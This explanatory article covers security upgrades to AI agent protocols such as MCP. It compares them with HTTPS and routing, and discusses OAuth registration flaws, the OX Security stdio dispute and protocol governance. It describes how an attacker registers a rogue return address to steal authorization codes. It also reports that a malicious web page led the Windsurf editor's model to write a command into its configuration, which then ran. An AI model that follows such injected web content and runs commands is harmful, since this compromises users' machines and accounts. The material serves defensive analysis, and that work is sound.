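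Checking also takes time and money. In the largest coding tests, AEP agents processed about four times as much text per task as A2A agents, though they completed more of the tasks. An assistant that checked every statement would be too slow to use, so its developer has to decide which statements matter enough to check. The ordinary software around the model should enforce the most important checks. For example, it could block payment for a "refundable" room until it had read the cancellation date from the hotel's signed terms, regardless of the model's confidence that the booking was flexible.

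## Will security upgrades to agent protocols stall as well?

Engineers designed most of routing's defences long before networks installed them. Bucknall and colleagues argue that agent protocols could face the same delay, because security gets harder to add as more people depend on a protocol. They describe practical obstacles, such as the cost of new software, interruptions during the change and the need to keep working with older systems. They also describe economic ones. Even an affordable upgrade may do little for whoever adopts it first, and people who are used to the price of an insecure product are less willing to pay for a safer one.

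These obstacles grow with adoption, and MCP has grown fast. It had tens of thousands of servers about 15 months after launch, whereas the internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of computers. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the conditions for a security deficit are present, but state that they "do not empirically establish any existing security deficit in MCP".

### How HTTPS became normal

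HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, originally sent everything unencrypted, so anyone on the route could read or alter it. HTTPS, the encrypted version, became a standard in 2000. For years, websites used it mostly for payments, where the card industry required it. In 2017, half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default. HTTPS required certificates, which cost money and were difficult even for experts to install.

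Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with making HTTPS widespread. Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automated their installation. Browsers began warning visitors to unencrypted sites, which gave the sites' owners a reason to switch. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. It also helped that a site could switch alone and protect its visitors at once, because their browsers already supported HTTPS.

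Two other upgrades lacked that advantage:

| Upgrade | Standardised | Adoption in October 2026 | Problem for early adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6, a larger address format | 1998 | About 50% of internet users | It does not work directly with the old format, so they have to run both |
| DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS records | 2005 | Below 10% | A signature protects only people whose software checks it |

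DNSSEC has the same two-sided problem as RPKI. IPv6 is a weaker precedent for security upgrades because its main purpose is to provide more addresses, but it does show how much incompatibility can hinder an upgrade.

### MCP replaces a registration method

Suppose the traveller wants her assistant to use a calendar service that it has never dealt with. MCP handles this with OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program access to an account without revealing the password. The assistant first has to register with the service's login server. Under the older method, dynamic client registration, this works as follows:

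1. The assistant sends the login server its name and a return address, and gets an identifier.
2. The traveller logs in and approves the connection.
3. The login server sends a one-time code to the return address.
4. The assistant exchanges the code for a token that opens her calendar.

The weakness is in step 1, where the login server may accept any name and return address. An attacker can register its own address, then send the traveller a link to the genuine login page. If she approves, the code goes to the attacker.

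Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, looked for this and other flaws:

| Group | Servers |
|---|---|
| Live remote MCP servers found | 7,973 |
| Required no authentication | 3,233 |
| Used OAuth | 2,428 |
| Used OAuth and advertised dynamic registration | 1,118 |
| Could be tested from start to finish | 119 |
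| Had at least one flaw in dynamic registration | 115 |
| Accepted any return address | 114 |

The often-quoted figure of 96.6% refers to 115 of 119 servers that the researchers chose for supporting dynamic registration, so it does not describe MCP servers in general. It is still alarming, because nearly half of the OAuth servers offered dynamic registration. The servers without authentication were a separate problem. Most of those the researchers sampled seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 internal company records, including customers' addresses and phone numbers.

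Zhou and colleagues blame the pace of change. MCP went from requiring no authentication to a fairly complete OAuth system in about a year, and many developers seem to have built only what they needed to make connections work. They chose dynamic registration because ready-made OAuth software included it.

Before that study, Carleton and Parecki (2025) had proposed a replacement in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*. The assistant's developer publishes a file on its own web domain, listing the assistant's name and permitted return addresses. The assistant gives the file's web address as its identifier, and the login server fetches the file and rejects any return address not listed there. An attacker cannot edit the genuine file. The attacker can publish a different file, but the login server can refuse unfamiliar domains or show the domain to the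 user.

Their reasons were partly about convenience. Dynamic registration requires a service to keep a growing database of clients and to trust what each client claims about itself. They also conceded that the new method does not remove one existing risk. If the genuine assistant receives its authorization code at an address on the user's own computer, a malicious program there can take over the address and present the genuine file.

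The change then went through these stages:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | MCP adopts OAuth and recommends dynamic registration |
| July 2025 | Carleton and Parecki propose metadata files |
| November 2025 | MCP prefers metadata files and keeps dynamic registration as a fallback |
| July 2026 | MCP formally deprecates dynamic registration |
| July 2027 | Earliest date at which a new version could remove it |

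Writing the replacement into the specification took less than five months, which is very fast by the standards of internet routing. Retiring the old method is much slower. Carleton and Parecki left it unchanged so that existing software would keep working, and Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) still specifies it as the fallback for clients when a login server does not support metadata files.

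The attacker can exploit the fallback even if the traveller's assistant doesn't use it. A calendar service that adds metadata files is therefore still as exposed as before if its open registration page accepts any return address. The service can fix this alone by restricting return addresses or closing the page, though closing it would cut off older clients. That makes this part of the upgrade easier than RPKI, where an address holder depends on other networks to check its records.

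### The OX Security dispute

An MCP server can also run on the user's own computer. The assistant starts the server by running a command from a configuration file, then exchanges text with the server over a channel called stdio. In April 2026 OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits pass this command to the operating system without checking it. If the command does not start an MCP server, the user sees an error, but the command has already run.

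This is dangerous when an outsider can influence the configuration. In Windsurf, an AI code editor, a malicious web page could cause the model to add a command to the configuration file, and the editor ran it without asking. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes successful attacks on six live platforms and a test in which nine of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a harmless stand-in for a malicious server. The 200,000-server figure is an upper limit, and OX sells protection against the flaw, so its estimates of scale deserve some caution. The attacks are better established, since vendors of several affected products have issued patches.

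OX asked Anthropic to fix the problem in the official kits. One proposal was manifest-only execution, which would let an assistant start only servers described in a verified file, instead of running any command it was given. Anthropic declined. According to OX, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and the design a secure default, and said developers were responsible for checking what reached the configuration.

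Bucknall and colleagues attribute this to MCP's trust model, which assumes that configurations come from someone the user trusts. Whoever builds the assistant is therefore responsible for protecting those configurations. MCP's *Security Policy* adds that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and that stdio "is not a sandbox". Other vendors defended the design because it lets developers run whatever they need.

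OX replied that the developers left with this job often lack the expertise for it. In *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, suggested to bdtechtalks that a less drastic change would be for the kits to block arbitrary commands by default and let developers enable them with a clearly labelled setting.

Anthropic is right that no check on a command can make a malicious program safe to run. But this does not answer OX's main complaint, which is about configurations that are not in fact trustworthy. A safe default would help with those, even if some developers switched it off. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that Anthropic changed its guidance to recommend using local servers with caution. According to Cantina, another security company, MCP already required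 assistants that offer one-click installation to show the exact command and get the user's explicit approval.

The episode is weaker evidence that upgrades stall than it first appears. Bucknall and colleagues correctly point out that manifest-only execution would have broken the way every existing local server starts, and that such a change becomes harder with each new server. Requiring manifests in 2024 would have broken nothing. But Anthropic's stated reasons concerned responsibility, not the difficulty of migration, so the dispute more closely resembles the early arguments about which of BGP's weaknesses needed fixing.

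### Equivalents of free certificates and browser warnings

Bucknall and colleagues suggest a counterpart for each of the changes that helped HTTPS:

| What helped HTTPS | Counterpart for agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Free, automated certificates | Free scanning and certification of MCP servers | Agreeing what a certificate should guarantee |
| Browser warnings | Official kits that warn about unverified servers | Making sure a person sees the warning |
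| Requirements for federal websites | Companies or government agencies that accept only verified servers | Having a finished standard to require |

A web certificate guarantees only that its holder controls a domain. A certificate that an MCP server belongs to Postmark could be just as precise, but one that a server is safe would be much harder to define. The first versions of the fake Postmark server were harmless, so they would have passed a scan. Certifiers would have to scan every update, and assistants would have to refuse any that had not been scanned.

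When MCP's own catalogue of public servers opened, its designers postponed source-code scanning and protection against malicious tool descriptions to future versions, relying on the community to report bad entries in the meantime.

Warnings could also work less well for agents than they did for browsers. A browser warns someone who is looking at the page, but an assistant may connect to a new server while the traveller is asleep, and the warning goes into a log or to the model itself. For unattended agents, a kit would have to refuse the connection by default, which is a bigger step than warning because some legitimate tasks would fail.

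Purchasing requirements seem the most promising of the three. Cloud companies' demands helped push networks to sign their addresses, and a large bank could similarly refuse any server without proper authentication. The bank could start with specific tests, such as whether a login server accepts any return address, without waiting for a general definition of safety.

### Who can decide on a breaking change?

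The IETF and MCP's maintainers have very different ways of deciding when to stop supporting an insecure feature. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025, and A2A joined in August 2026. The foundation controls the budget and admits projects, while MCP's maintainers control the protocol.

| | IETF | MCP and its foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Open working groups seek rough consensus, and a steering group gives final approval | Six core maintainers decide, and two lead maintainers can veto |
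| Who is represented | Anyone may take part as an individual | Eight companies have a seat each on the foundation's board, and the next tier of members shares one |
| How leaders are replaced | Most serve two-year terms, and a committee drawn by lot appoints them | Lead maintainers serve for life, and the community cannot remove them |

The eight companies are Amazon's AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only they sit on the foundation's technical committee, and the foundation's charter allows no more than eight companies at this level. All of MCP's current leaders work for these companies. For the foundation's first three years, Anthropic, Block or OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter. Bucknall and colleagues warn that leaders could favour their employers' products or refuse a security measure their employers disliked, though they do not accuse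 anyone of abusing this power.

Fast-moving software projects do not have to work this way. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in data centres, elects its steering committee to two-year terms. PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, has a lead maintainer for life, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove that person.

The IETF has critics as well. Companies pay many of its participants to take part, even though participants formally speak for themselves. Between 2010 and 2019, the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32% to 42% of the drafts. Critics also say the IETF's confrontational style drives away non-profit organisations.

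Neither the IETF nor MCP's maintainers can make anyone install an upgrade. But MCP's maintainers, unlike the IETF, control the official software kits as well as the specification, so this small group can probably deliver a fix quickly when it wants one. When it doesn't, as in the OX dispute, outsiders have no vote or appeal. The IETF's process offers more ways to object, and the long disputes over BGP show how much delay that can cause.

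MCP's rules for retiring features have already changed as its user base has grown. The maintainers once added a way to send several messages together, then removed it in the next version, three months later, without any transition. Under the *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026), they must now normally wait at least 12 months before removing a feature. They can shorten this to 90 days if the feature poses an active security risk that can't be reduced without removing it. Dynamic registration probably does not qualify for the shorter period, since servers can reduce the risk by restricting return addresses.

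The policy partly supports Bucknall and colleagues' argument, because users of an established protocol need longer notice. But it was also a response to large companies, which had told the maintainers that supporting old versions indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt". Before the policy, a feature could remain half-retired with no end date. Even now, the maintainers may leave a deprecated feature in place for as long as they like, and a software kit can keep supporting it through older versions of the specification.

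### What official standards bodies have produced

In February 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to promote trusted adoption of agents. As of early October, Bucknall and colleagues list two pieces of work under it: a concept paper on identifying agents and authorising their actions, and a request for comments on agent security. Neither is a standard that a government could require its suppliers to meet. The International Telecommunication Union (a United Nations agency) and a Chinese government research academy have also begun work on agent standards.

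The IETF's most directly relevant work is *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), on which MCP's new registration method is based. Aaron Parecki also co-wrote the MCP proposal, and IETF slides list MCP as one of the document's intended users. The document was still a draft in July 2026, eight months after MCP had made the method its first choice for clients and servers with no previous relationship. Carleton and Parecki acknowledged that the draft might change or contain undiscovered problems. They judged the risk acceptable because dynamic registration was causing trouble even though it was a finished standard.

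Bucknall and colleagues think official bodies should expect industry to move first. In the 1980s governments and large manufacturers backed OSI, a family of network protocols that international committees planned in detail before anyone had working versions. Meanwhile, TCP/IP, the rival family that the internet uses, spread. By the early 1990s many of the OSI committees were arranging their work by email over TCP/IP. An agent standard that takes several years could also be overtaken, so NIST would probably have more influence by testing and endorsing methods that developers already use.

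### Faster than routing, or slower?

The best reason to expect faster upgrades is MCP's shared software kits. On 28 July 2026 the project released a version that removed the opening exchange between client and server and the sessions that followed it, so existing software had to change. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that all four main kits supported the new version the same day, and that developers download these kits nearly half a billion times a month. BGP has nothing comparable, because router makers and thousands of network operators each upgrade on their own schedules.

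But developers had asked for this change because it makes servers cheaper and easier to run at scale. Their willingness to rewrite software for their own benefit does not prove that they would do so to protect somebody else's users. The release also included security improvements, such as a required check that a login response comes from the right server. Developers who upgrade for convenience will therefore get some security with it, which is the kind of bundling that Ozment and Schechter considered.

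MCP also has far fewer clients than servers. If the makers of the most popular assistants agreed to reject servers with known flaws, server owners would have a strong reason to fix those flaws, as website owners did when browsers began to show warnings.

However, tens of thousands of servers belong to separate owners, and a new kit protects only those who install and configure it properly. If 95% of 70,000 servers upgraded, 3,500 would not, and assistants whose users needed those servers would have to keep supporting the old methods. Rival protocols add to the work, although having MCP and A2A in the same foundation may help. AI coding assistants could also slow progress. Bustan argues that they readily write code that connects to MCP but rarely assess whether its design is safe.

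The most serious obstacle is that some upgrades do not exist yet. HTTPS and RPKI worked long before most people used them, whereas nobody has a reliable defense against prompt injection. The weaknesses also change whenever a company updates its model. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of securing the internet should be "taken as a lower bound" for the difficulty of securing agents. That seems right for manipulation through language but too pessimistic for ordinary software flaws, which the makers of a few kits and assistants can fix for many users at once.

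Upgrades that a new kit can switch on by default will therefore probably spread within a year or two. Those that every server owner must configure will take longer, and those that need several companies to act together, such as signed permissions that one company issues and another checks, will probably take longest. Dynamic registration offers an early test of this prediction. Zhou and colleagues counted 1,118 servers that advertised it, and repeating their survey after July 2027 could show how many have stopped.
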